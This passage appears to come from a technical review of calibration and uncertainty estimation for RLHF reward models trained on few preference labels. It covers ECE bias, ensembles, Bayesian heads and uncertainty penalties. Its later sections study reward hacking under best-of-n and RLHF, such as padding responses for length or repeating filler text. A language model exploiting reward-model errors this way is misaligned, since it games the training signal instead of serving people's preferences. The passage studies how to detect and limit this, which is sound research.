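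Labels that share a prompt or a rater also contain less information than the same number of independent labels. If there are k labels per prompt and their errors have correlation ρ, then n labels are equivalent to about n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten labels on each of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the 100 labels are equivalent to about 27. In this case, a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts gives valid intervals, but resampling single labels makes them too narrow.

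### The log score, the Brier score and ECE

Let p be the predicted probability that a person picks the first response, and let y be 1 if the person does and 0 otherwise. To compute ECE, the developer groups the predictions into bins. Bin k contains n_k of the n predictions, with average prediction p̄_k and average label ȳ_k.

| Measure | Definition | Value if p is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (the negative of the log score) | average of −log(probability given to the actual choice) | 0.693 |
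| Brier score | average of (p − y)² | 0.25 |
| ECE | Σ (n_k / n) × \|ȳ_k − p̄_k\| | 0 |

Lower is better for all three. The log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimises their expected value. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is label noise, which no model can remove. When people choose a response 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.98 has an expected Brier score of 0.29 and an expected log loss of 1.19. A prediction of 0.5 would do better on both. Log loss penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. One wrong prediction at 0.999 adds 0.07 to the average log loss over 100 labels, so reporting both scores and inspecting the few pairs with the highest loss is worthwhile.

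Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. If the developer counts each pair in both orders, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of exactly zero, although it has learned nothing about which responses people prefer.

Counting both orders means adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped, the prediction changed to 1 − p and the label to 1 − y. *RewardUQ* does this because the order of the responses is arbitrary and would otherwise affect the bins. The copies add no evidence, since each original label determines its copy. Log loss and the Brier score are the same with or without them. Software that treats 100 pairs and their copies as 200 independent observations will report standard errors that are too small by a factor of √2.

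If each pair is listed in both orders, the number of equal-width bins should be even. With 15 bins, the middle one covers predictions from 0.47 to 0.53 and contains both copies of any pair that falls in it, so its average label and average prediction are both exactly 0.5, which hides any calibration error there. A simpler approach is to list each pair once, under the response that the model favours, and count how often people agree with the model.

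A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. For a calibrated model, the points lie near the diagonal. When each pair is counted in both orders, an overconfident model gives a curve flatter than the diagonal and an underconfident one gives an S-shape. Each point needs an interval. If people agree with the model on 8 of the 10 pairs in a bin, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%. For 40 of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%.

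### An ECE of 0.10 from a perfect model

Suppose people choose the favoured response with a probability close to 0.8 in every pair, and the model predicts these probabilities exactly. The developer sorts 100 held-out labels into ten bins of ten. On average, eight labels in a bin should agree with the favoured response, but exactly eight agree only 30% of the time. The count differs from eight by 0.97 labels on average, so the average ECE is 0.097. Errors above and below the prediction don't cancel, because ECE takes absolute values before adding.

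The table shows the average ECE of this perfect model for other test sets. All the bins in a test set have the same number of labels.

| Held-out labels | Two bins | Five bins | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.097 |
| 300 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with a simulated image classifier. The classifier was perfectly calibrated, but estimates from samples of 200 images sorted into 15 bins systematically showed a large calibration error. Another simulation measured how large a calibration error had to be for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to detect it. With fewer than 500 labels, the test reliably detected only errors above ten percentage points. Detecting an error of two points took more than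 10,000 labels.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the bias also distorts comparisons, because its size differs between models. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are all 0.95 would have an average ECE of 0.060 on the same ten bins of ten pairs. It would look better calibrated than the perfectly calibrated model at 0.8 only because its pairs are easier.

### Getting more from the same labels

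The easiest remedy is to use fewer bins. Using two bins instead of ten halves the bias in the 100-label example, though overconfidence and underconfidence can then cancel within a bin. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of labels gave less bias than bins of equal width. They also proposed adding bins for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. When they chose recalibration methods for ten image classifiers, using this rule led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for seven of them, while using the usual ECE did so for three.

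A second remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) does this using, for each bin, a normal distribution centred on the average label ȳ_k with variance ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) / n_k. The estimated bias is the average distance between draws from this distribution and the prediction, minus the observed gap between ȳ_k and the prediction.

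With ten labels per bin, the correction is only partial. When the true probability is 0.8, all ten people agree with the model in 11% of bins, which makes the estimated variance zero and leaves those bins uncorrected. In the 100-label example, the correction lowers the perfect model's average ECE from 0.097 to about 0.05. Squared errors are easier to correct, because subtracting ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) / (n_k − 1) from (ȳ_k − p̄_k)² gives the right answer on average for any bin with at least two labels, although single estimates can be negative.

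The developer can use simulation instead of a formula to estimate the range of ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get on the held-out pairs. The developer keeps the pairs and their predictions fixed, draws new labels at random using the predicted probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the example, about 4% of the simulated values would be above 0.14, so an observed ECE of 0.10 is no reason for concern.

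An ECE below 0.14 on 100 labels can still hide a large calibration error. If the model predicts 0.8 and people agree only 70% of the time, its ECE exceeds 0.14 in only about four test sets out of ten. Putting all 100 labels in one bin and comparing 80% with the overall agreement rate detects the same error about six times in ten, with a similar rate of false alarms. When predictions vary more, the temperature from the last sections on recalibration has the same advantage, since it uses every label to estimate one number. *T-Cal* (2022) similarly reports formal calibration tests alongside its bias-corrected errors, which are often too small to interpret alone.

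Cross-validation lets every label serve as a test label. The developer divides 300 labels into five groups by prompt, fits the model to four groups, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been predicted once. This produces 300 test predictions, three times as many as a fixed test set of 100. They come from models trained on 240 labels, so they slightly understate how well the final model, trained on all 300, will do. Repeating the procedure with new groups averages out the effect of any particular split, but it doesn't add any labels.

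The developer should put the predictions from all five groups into the same bins before computing the ECE. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model with predictions around 0.8 will then score 0.057, compared with about 0.13 if the developer computes an ECE for each group of 60 and averages the five results.

To compare two models, the developer should subtract their losses on each preference pair. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 for every pair, and one model predicts 0.8 while the other predicts 0.9. On 100 labels, their average log losses have standard errors of 0.055 and 0.088, but the standard error of the difference is only 0.032 because both models have high losses on the same pairs. Even so, the overconfident model will have the lower average loss in about 8% of such samples.

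### Several labels on one pair

A second label on a pair can reveal errors that bins conceal. Let q be the true probability for a pair, and let y₁ and y₂ be the answers of two people chosen independently. Then

average of (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) = (q − p)²

Averaging this product over pairs estimates the squared error of the individual probabilities without using bins. The earlier length-only model predicts 0.70 where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. Its calibration error is zero, but the product averages 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 per pair. With two labels on each of 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.022, so an estimate of 0.04 would suggest that the probabilities are wrong but not establish it. With 200 pairs, the error would usually be clear.

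For a fixed number of labels, labeling new pairs gives a more precise estimate of average calibration than collecting repeat labels. In the same example, one label on each of 100 pairs estimates the agreement rate with a standard error of 0.046. With ten labels on each of ten pairs, the standard error is 0.075, because ten pairs may not be typical.

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) used both designs to train AI judges. One training method used ten labels on each of 5,000 prompts, and another used one label on each of 50,000 prompts. The paper then tested the judges on 1,000 prompts with ten labels each. All of the roughly 110,000 labels came from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, because existing datasets rarely have enough raters per pair. The test therefore measures agreement with the variation in one model's answers, which may be quite different from the variation among people.

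### Checking the uncertainty itself

Intervals for margins are harder to check than probabilities, because even ten labels on a pair leave the true margin far too uncertain.

Agreement between two people is easier to check. The model's predicted chance that two people give the same answer is the average of p² + (1 − p)² over the posterior. That is 50% for the formal and casual responses and 96% for the two answers about Icelandic law, although the model predicts 0.5 for both pairs. Two labels on each of 20 pairs like the legal one should produce about 19 agreements. If they produce 12, the model is treating label noise as epistemic uncertainty.

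*RewardUQ* instead tests bounds on the preference probability. It groups pairs by their lower bound and computes

expected bound calibration error (EBCE) = Σ (n_k / n) × max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0)

Upper bounds give the same value once each pair appears in both orders. This is the looser test described earlier, which bounds of 0 and 1 always pass. A model with calibrated probabilities and intervals of zero width also has an EBCE of zero, so a low value doesn't show that the width of the bounds is informative.

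*RewardUQ* also counts confident errors. It calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and counts an error if the label favours the lower-scoring response. With human labels, some of these errors are unavoidable. If the margin is certainly between 0.2 and 0.4, the model is right to be confident about which response more people prefer, but about 43% of people will still choose the other one. A fair test compares the number of confident errors with the number the model predicts. If it makes 30 confident predictions, each with a probability of 0.8, six errors are expected and 15 would be alarming.

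A developer can know the true margins by generating labels from an oracle, a model whose probabilities are treated as the truth, as Gleave and Irving did to test ensembles. A developer with 300 real labels can use an existing reward model as the oracle, draw 300 artificial labels from its probabilities, fit the new model to them, and count how often the new model's 90% intervals contain the oracle's margins. The developer needs to repeat this with fresh artificial labels, because all the intervals from one fit share the same mistakes. The oracle should also use different features from the new model, because otherwise the simulation leaves out the possibility that the embedding is missing something people care about.

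### What *RewardUQ* found

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models so far. It tested four:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen embedding | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | eight adapters of rank 16 | 4 billion |
| Dropout after DPO | 20 random masks before the final layer | 4 billion |
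| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on a frozen embedding | 32 billion |

The starting models came from Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models. The new training data came from the public collections UltraFeedback, Skywork and Tulu 3.

The researchers chose learning rates, penalties and similar settings on about 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They first required an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01, then ranked the remaining candidates with a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. If a is the model's accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs with confident true and confident false predictions, the score is

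CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / (1 − a + 0.2a)

This score barely rewards useful uncertainty. For example, a model with 80% accuracy might be confident about half of its correct predictions and a tenth of its wrong ones. It would score 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.40 it would score if it claimed to be certain about everything.

On RewardBench, the Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings but scored below the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Models already tuned for rewards were more accurate and made a larger number of confident correct predictions, especially when the method kept the embedding frozen. Gains diminished as models grew, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose.

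The detailed calibration analysis covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, and its occasional confident predictions were slightly overconfident. Across all experiments, ECE mostly stayed below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04, but EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

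An ECE just under 0.1 is not very reassuring, since a model with that score could predict 90% where 80% would be right. RewardBench is also an odd test of human preference probabilities because its pairs have an intended winner instead of a sample of votes. A model that correctly expected people to disagree would look underconfident there.

The main limitation for this subject is that the training datasets were large, with about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. Even the smallest was roughly 200 times the size of a set of 300 labels. With only 300 labels, the prior matters far more, and the ranking of the methods could easily change.

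### Calibration with fewer labels

Few studies both vary the number of preference labels and report calibration. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* does, with reliability diagrams for models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on different amounts of human data. Calibration improved with more labels and with larger models. The test set had 50,719 comparisons, so small-sample bias is not a concern. But the diagrams check only each ensemble's average probabilities, not the spread among its members' predictions.

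Of these studies, Zhou and Biyik's has the label count closest to a few hundred, but it measures ECE on simulated robots, and the result is hard to interpret, as explained earlier. Laplace-LoRA achieved low ECE with a small training set, but on questions that have correct answers. None of these studies establishes how well calibrated uncertainty methods are on a few hundred human judgments of text.

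Published ECE values also measure different things. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% on RewardBench after training on about 130,000 samples, compared with 26.7% for the base language model. Its model rates a single response from 1 to 9, and the test checks the model's confidence that a response is bad, normal or good. We can infer little from this about how well the model estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another.

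*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures a third quantity, the probability that a response is the best of four. On RewardBench 2, more accurate reward models tended to be better calibrated, though this relationship was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. The paper also proves that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on longer rankings.

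In one of their examples, all six orders of three items are equally likely. A model gives probability 1/3 each to the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then 1/2, which is correct, but the model gives item 2 only a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3. A developer who needs to know which of several responses people like best should collect some labels that record that choice directly.

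### Whose preferences the probabilities should match

The calibration target depends on whose choices count and how the developer combines them. Suppose each person picks response A with probability 0.7. The majority among five people will pick A 84% of the time. A model that predicts 0.70 is calibrated for the next person but looks underconfident when compared with majority votes, which many datasets record as the label.

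*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes representing a population by several weighted reward functions that together match the split of opinion on each pair of responses. If 70% of people prefer response A, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The error is the squared difference between these two shares, averaged over pairs. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, in which errors on different pairs can cancel.

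The observed share comes from only a few raters, which adds q(1 − q)/n to the expected squared error for a pair with n raters and a true share of q. With four raters and a true share of 0.7, even a perfect set of reward functions would have an expected measured error of about 0.05. This term is the same for every model, so on average it doesn't change which model scores best, but it makes the reported error too high.

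The paper trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, fitting each new model to the errors left by the earlier ones. The datasets averaged 3.5 to 10 raters per pair, though one used scores from models instead of people. Two to four reward models together often matched the split among raters better than any single reward function that always votes for its higher-scoring response.

That is a weak standard for a model that produces probabilities. On a pair that divides people 63 to 37, always voting for the majority's choice gives a squared error of 0.137, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.017. A single Bradley-Terry model could also predict 0.63 and have no error. Using several reward functions adds a set of consistent viewpoints, each of which can be used to train a separate language model. These viewpoints don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different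 mixtures of opinion produce the same splits on pairs.

Matching the population is not always the right aim. The paper suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on highly contested or sensitive questions. For medical answers, a developer might want probabilities that match clinicians' preferences rather than patients'. If the held-out labels come from the wrong group, checking calibration against them won't reveal the mistake, so the developer has to choose the group before collecting labels.

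## Whether the uncertainty holds when responses are selected by score

The calibration checks in the last section use random pairs, but best-of-n sampling and RLHF favour responses that the reward model overrates. A model can therefore be calibrated on random pairs and still be badly overconfident about the responses selected by its scores.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased, but the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5, so the highest score is on average 2.5 points too high. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.5-point lead over a typical response implies a 92% chance of being preferred, when the true chance is 50%.

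| Equally good responses | Average error of the highest score | Implied chance of beating a typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 12,500 | 3.9 | 98% |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which gives the figures for 3 and 30 options, describes the same effect for any decision based on estimated values. Its remedy is to model the uncertainty explicitly and adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods.

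### What a correct prior does

Posterior means already account for selection if the model's assumptions are right. Suppose the true rewards of the 100 responses and the errors in their scores both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the scores is then error, so a response with score x has a posterior mean of x/2. On average, the highest-scoring response has a score of 3.5 and a true reward of 1.8, which is also its average posterior mean. The posterior is already conditioned on every score, so knowing which was highest adds no information. If all the responses are equally good, the correct prior has no variance in true reward, and every posterior mean is 0.

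If the developer assumes the wrong prior, the correction will be too small or too large. A developer who assumes that true rewards have a standard deviation of 3 will multiply each score by 0.9 and expect the winner's reward to be 3.2, which is 1.4 too high. One who assumes a standard deviation of 0.5 will expect it to be 0.7, which is 1.1 too low.

These mistakes are fairly harmless when all the errors have the same size. The same response wins under any of these priors, and the overconfidence shows up on random held-out pairs, so temperature scaling can largely correct it. Errors of unequal size are more harmful. Under the correct prior, a response with a score of 3 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 2.4, while one with a score of 4 and an error standard deviation of 2 has a posterior mean of 0.8. Best-of-n sampling on the raw scores would pick the second response.

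### Errors that random pairs miss

Random pairs provide little information about errors that are rare in ordinary responses but common among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose 1% of responses contain a phrase that adds 6 points to the score without making the response any better, and scores otherwise have a standard deviation of 1. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the phrase can change the expected calibration error by at most about 0.02. But a set of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including at least one with the phrase, and when it does, a response with the phrase nearly always has the highest score.

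Reinforcement learning can also produce responses that the original language model would almost never write. Yang and colleagues give an example from a language model trained with RLHF for too long. Asked for a company that gives back to its community, the model repeatedly wrote that companies should ensure integrity, compliance and quality. The reward model scored this response at 7.1, while a larger reward model scored it at −0.9.

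The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence roughly measures how far each method moves from the original language model. For best-of-n sampling, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for 100 responses and 8.4 for 12,500. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, it reached between 50 and 100. Best-of-n sampling would need more than 10²² responses to reach 50, so uncertainty estimates that are reliable under best-of-n sampling may still fail in reinforcement learning.

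### Penalising uncertainty

If the posterior were exactly right and only the average reward mattered, developers could simply choose by posterior mean. Penalties are a safeguard against posterior means that are too high where labels are scarce. Write μ for the posterior mean of a response's reward and s for its standard deviation. The usual penalised rewards are

- μ − k s
- μ − k s²
- a low quantile of the posterior, which for a normal posterior is μ − 1.28 s at the 10% level

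For a normal posterior, taking a quantile is the same as subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation s from the mean. A variance penalty is harsher on very uncertain responses. Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and response B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.2. With k = 1, subtracting ks gives 1.5 for A and 1.8 for B, so B scores higher. Subtracting ks² gives 1.75 for A and 1.56 for B, so A scores higher.

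The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores affects the two penalties differently. If independent uncertainty about that constant adds 25 to the variance of every response's score, the variance penalty lowers all the scores for that prompt equally, so the ranking doesn't change. But the standard deviations of A and B become 5.02 and 5.14, so the standard deviation penalty barely distinguishes them. Centring the rewards within each prompt, as is done with ensembles, avoids this.

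### Which assumptions give which penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026) derives several of these rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can replace the posterior for a response's reward with a less favourable distribution, at a cost of τ times the KL divergence between the two. Here τ is also the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. The lowest total of expected reward and cost that the adversary can reach is

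r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

where E is the average over the posterior. Expanding this in powers of 1/τ gives μ − s²/(2τ), followed by terms for skewness and heavier tails. Those later terms are zero for a normal posterior.

| Assumption | Reward to use |
|---|---|
| Very large τ, so the adversary can change almost nothing | μ |
| Normal posterior | μ − s²/(2τ) |
| Normal posterior, with the adversary's strength chosen separately | μ − k s² |
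| τ close to zero, so the adversary can change anything | the lowest plausible reward, or the lowest score in an ensemble |

For posteriors with heavy tails, where the exponential average is unstable, the paper suggests using low quantiles instead.

The normal formula can be very inaccurate for an ensemble. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

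| τ | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At τ = 0.1, the normal formula gives a reward far below any member's prediction. The paper notes this problem but still recommends the formula as the default when the ensemble is small, because small ensembles give poor estimates of the later terms.

Setting the penalty to 1/(2τ) removes a hyperparameter by assuming that two parameters are equal. One limits how far the language model moves, and the other expresses distrust of the posterior. The paper uses τ for both for simplicity and acknowledges that they could differ. The penalty also does not follow from Bayes' rule. Averaging the ordinary RLHF objective over the posterior leaves only the posterior mean μ, because the objective is linear in the reward. The paper also derives an optimistic version, which treats exp(r/τ)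 as a probability of success and adds s²/(2τ) instead of subtracting it.

Calibration is essential when the coefficient is fixed. If s is half its correct value, the variance penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Tuning the coefficient by experiment can compensate for such an error if the error is similar for all responses.

### An early test with a small reward model

Yang and colleagues tested both penalties in 2024, using Laplace-LoRA to estimate the variance of each score. In place of human labellers, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had fitted to human preferences. They used it to label pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those labels. Next, they generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with the language model. They selected among these responses with the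 small reward model and evaluated the selections with the large one.

For each n, they averaged over every possible set of n responses from the 12,500. If the responses are sorted from lowest to highest score, the one at position i has the highest score in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(12,500, n) possible sets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One weighted sum therefore gives the exact average.

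Without a penalty, the small model's score for the selected response kept rising with n, but the large model's score eventually fell. Subtracting a penalty gave considerably better results, as measured by the large model. The two kinds of penalty performed similarly, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better. An ensemble without penalties also did much better than a single model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further.

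The single-model comparison isolates the value of the uncertainty estimates, because the Laplace approximation leaves the central reward unchanged. The ensemble's advantage over one model, however, could come entirely from better average rewards. Combining the methods also required assuming that the members' errors are independent. Under that assumption, the average of five members, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 0.2. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the correct value would be 0.84.

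The labels were unusually clean for preference data, since one model produced all of them and later judged the results. Yang and colleagues show results for a range of k, whereas a developer with few labels has to choose one value. They mention a benefit in RLHF in their conclusion, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

### Larger models and human labels

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, also from 2024, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and human labels. It trained an ensemble of five LoRA adapters and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the reward during reinforcement learning. A separate reward model scored the resulting language model higher than one trained with ordinary RLHF. However, ordinary RLHF used a single reward model, so the comparison doesn't separate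 the effect of the penalty from that of averaging.

A smaller experiment on summaries separates the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. Training on the ensemble's average reward still reduced quality, and adding the penalty to the same ensemble prevented the decline in runs with four random seeds. The labels in that experiment came from the judging model, not from people. The paper says the penalty can be too cautious about good responses that are somewhat unusual. It also reports an ECE of 0.485 for the 7-billion-parameter ensemble. A model with the same 72% accuracy that always gave its preferred response a 50% chance would have an ECE of only 0.22, so the reported figure probably measures something other than ordinary calibration.

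Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty that needs no preference labels in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The penalty for a new response is the network's squared prediction error. A language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 responses per question, and Yu and colleagues counted how often the selected response had the correct answer.

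| Questions | Reward only, at the best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on two of them it worked better alone than with the reward model. The gain there seems to come from avoiding strange responses. This is useful, but the penalty doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty about human preferences, because it would be the same whether the reward model had learned from 50 labels or 50,000. On the two sets the network had not trained on, using the reward alone with a smaller n also beat combining it with the penalty at n = 512. Developers should therefore compare any penalty with drawing fewer responses.

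Hong and colleagues cite another method, by Lou and colleagues, which combines an ensemble with networks that output a mean and a variance. It improved both reinforcement learning and best-of-n results. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reinforcement learning's many other settings would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Its rankings therefore don't show which method would hold up best when responses are selected by score.

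### Better rewards without an uncertainty penalty

A reward model can also resist selection because its rewards are more accurate. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, take this approach. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), first released in February 2026, computes

r = Σ θⱼ Φⱼ

over 1,024 factors. The activation θⱼ measures how strongly factor j appears in a response, and Φⱼ is that factor's weight for all responses. Neither can be negative, and their priors favour values near zero. The aim is for each response to activate few factors, and for factors that reflect superficial qualities, such as length, to get almost no weight.

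A network turns the embedding into a probability distribution over each activation. Training maximises the average log-likelihood of the labels minus η times the KL divergences of the activations and weights from their priors. The standard variational method would set η to 1 for the activations, but Duan and colleagues use 0.00001. The prior therefore barely influences the activations, and there is no reason to expect their spread to be calibrated.

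The table compares BNRM with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, both built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the wrong response is deliberately longer and better formatted.

| Measure | Bradley-Terry | BNRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy, 40,000 training pairs | 64.5% | 72.5% |
| The same, with a quarter of the labels reversed | 61.1% | 67.6% |
| RewardBench accuracy, 400,000 training pairs | 68.2% | 73.2% |
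| Correlation between length and reward, RM-Bench hard | 0.488 | 0.123 |
| Accuracy, RM-Bench hard | 33.6% | 36% |

BNRM greatly reduced the correlation with length without using length labels, but it still scored the wrong response higher in nearly two-thirds of the hard pairs. The non-negative weights may be part of the problem, because a factor that detects a flaw can never lower the score. For example, one of the 20 factors with the largest weights responds to poor safety behaviour, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon.

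With 1,000 training pairs, BNRM matched the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model trained on 20,000. This could mean developers need far fewer labels, but BNRM's learning rate was five times the Bradley-Terry model's. At the batch size Duan and colleagues report, two passes through 1,000 pairs take only about 83 steps, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on that many pairs may have barely begun to learn.

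In best-of-n tests with up to 405 responses, a larger reward model rated BNRM's choices above those of the ordinary model, whose choices got worse as n grew. The reinforcement learning results are less clear. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points on eight benchmarks for two language models, but their individual scores give gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 because the averages they list for the original models are too low. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses and preferred the trained model's in 51% of their judgments and the original model's in 31%. Neither comparison shows whether BNRM's uncertainty helped. Duan and colleagues subtract no uncertainty penalty and report no measure of calibration, so better rewards are the simplest explanation for the gains.

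### Errors that every plausible reward function shares

An uncertainty penalty cannot detect an error that all the plausible reward functions share. Suppose the longer response in the labelled pairs was usually better because it contained more information, and the reward model has learned to reward length itself. Hundreds of labels fit this pattern, so the posterior for the weight on length has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.05. Padding a response by 5 units then adds 5 to its reward and 0.25 to its standard deviation. With k = 1, the penalty removes only 0.25 of that increase, so the padded response still gains 4.75.

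More padding makes this worse under a standard deviation penalty, because the reward and the penalty grow in proportion. The variance penalty grows with the square of the added length, so it stops the gain, but only after 200 units. Ensembles have the same weakness because their members often share errors.

Finding such errors requires human labels on the selected responses. For each of 50 prompts, a developer can ask people to compare the selected response with a random response to the same prompt, then count how often they prefer the selected one. If the reward model gives the selected responses a 90% chance of being preferred on average, people should prefer about 45 of them. If the model is calibrated, the chance that they prefer 39 or fewer is below 1%. The developer can add these labels to the training data, but the retrained model will select different responses, which will need a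 new check.
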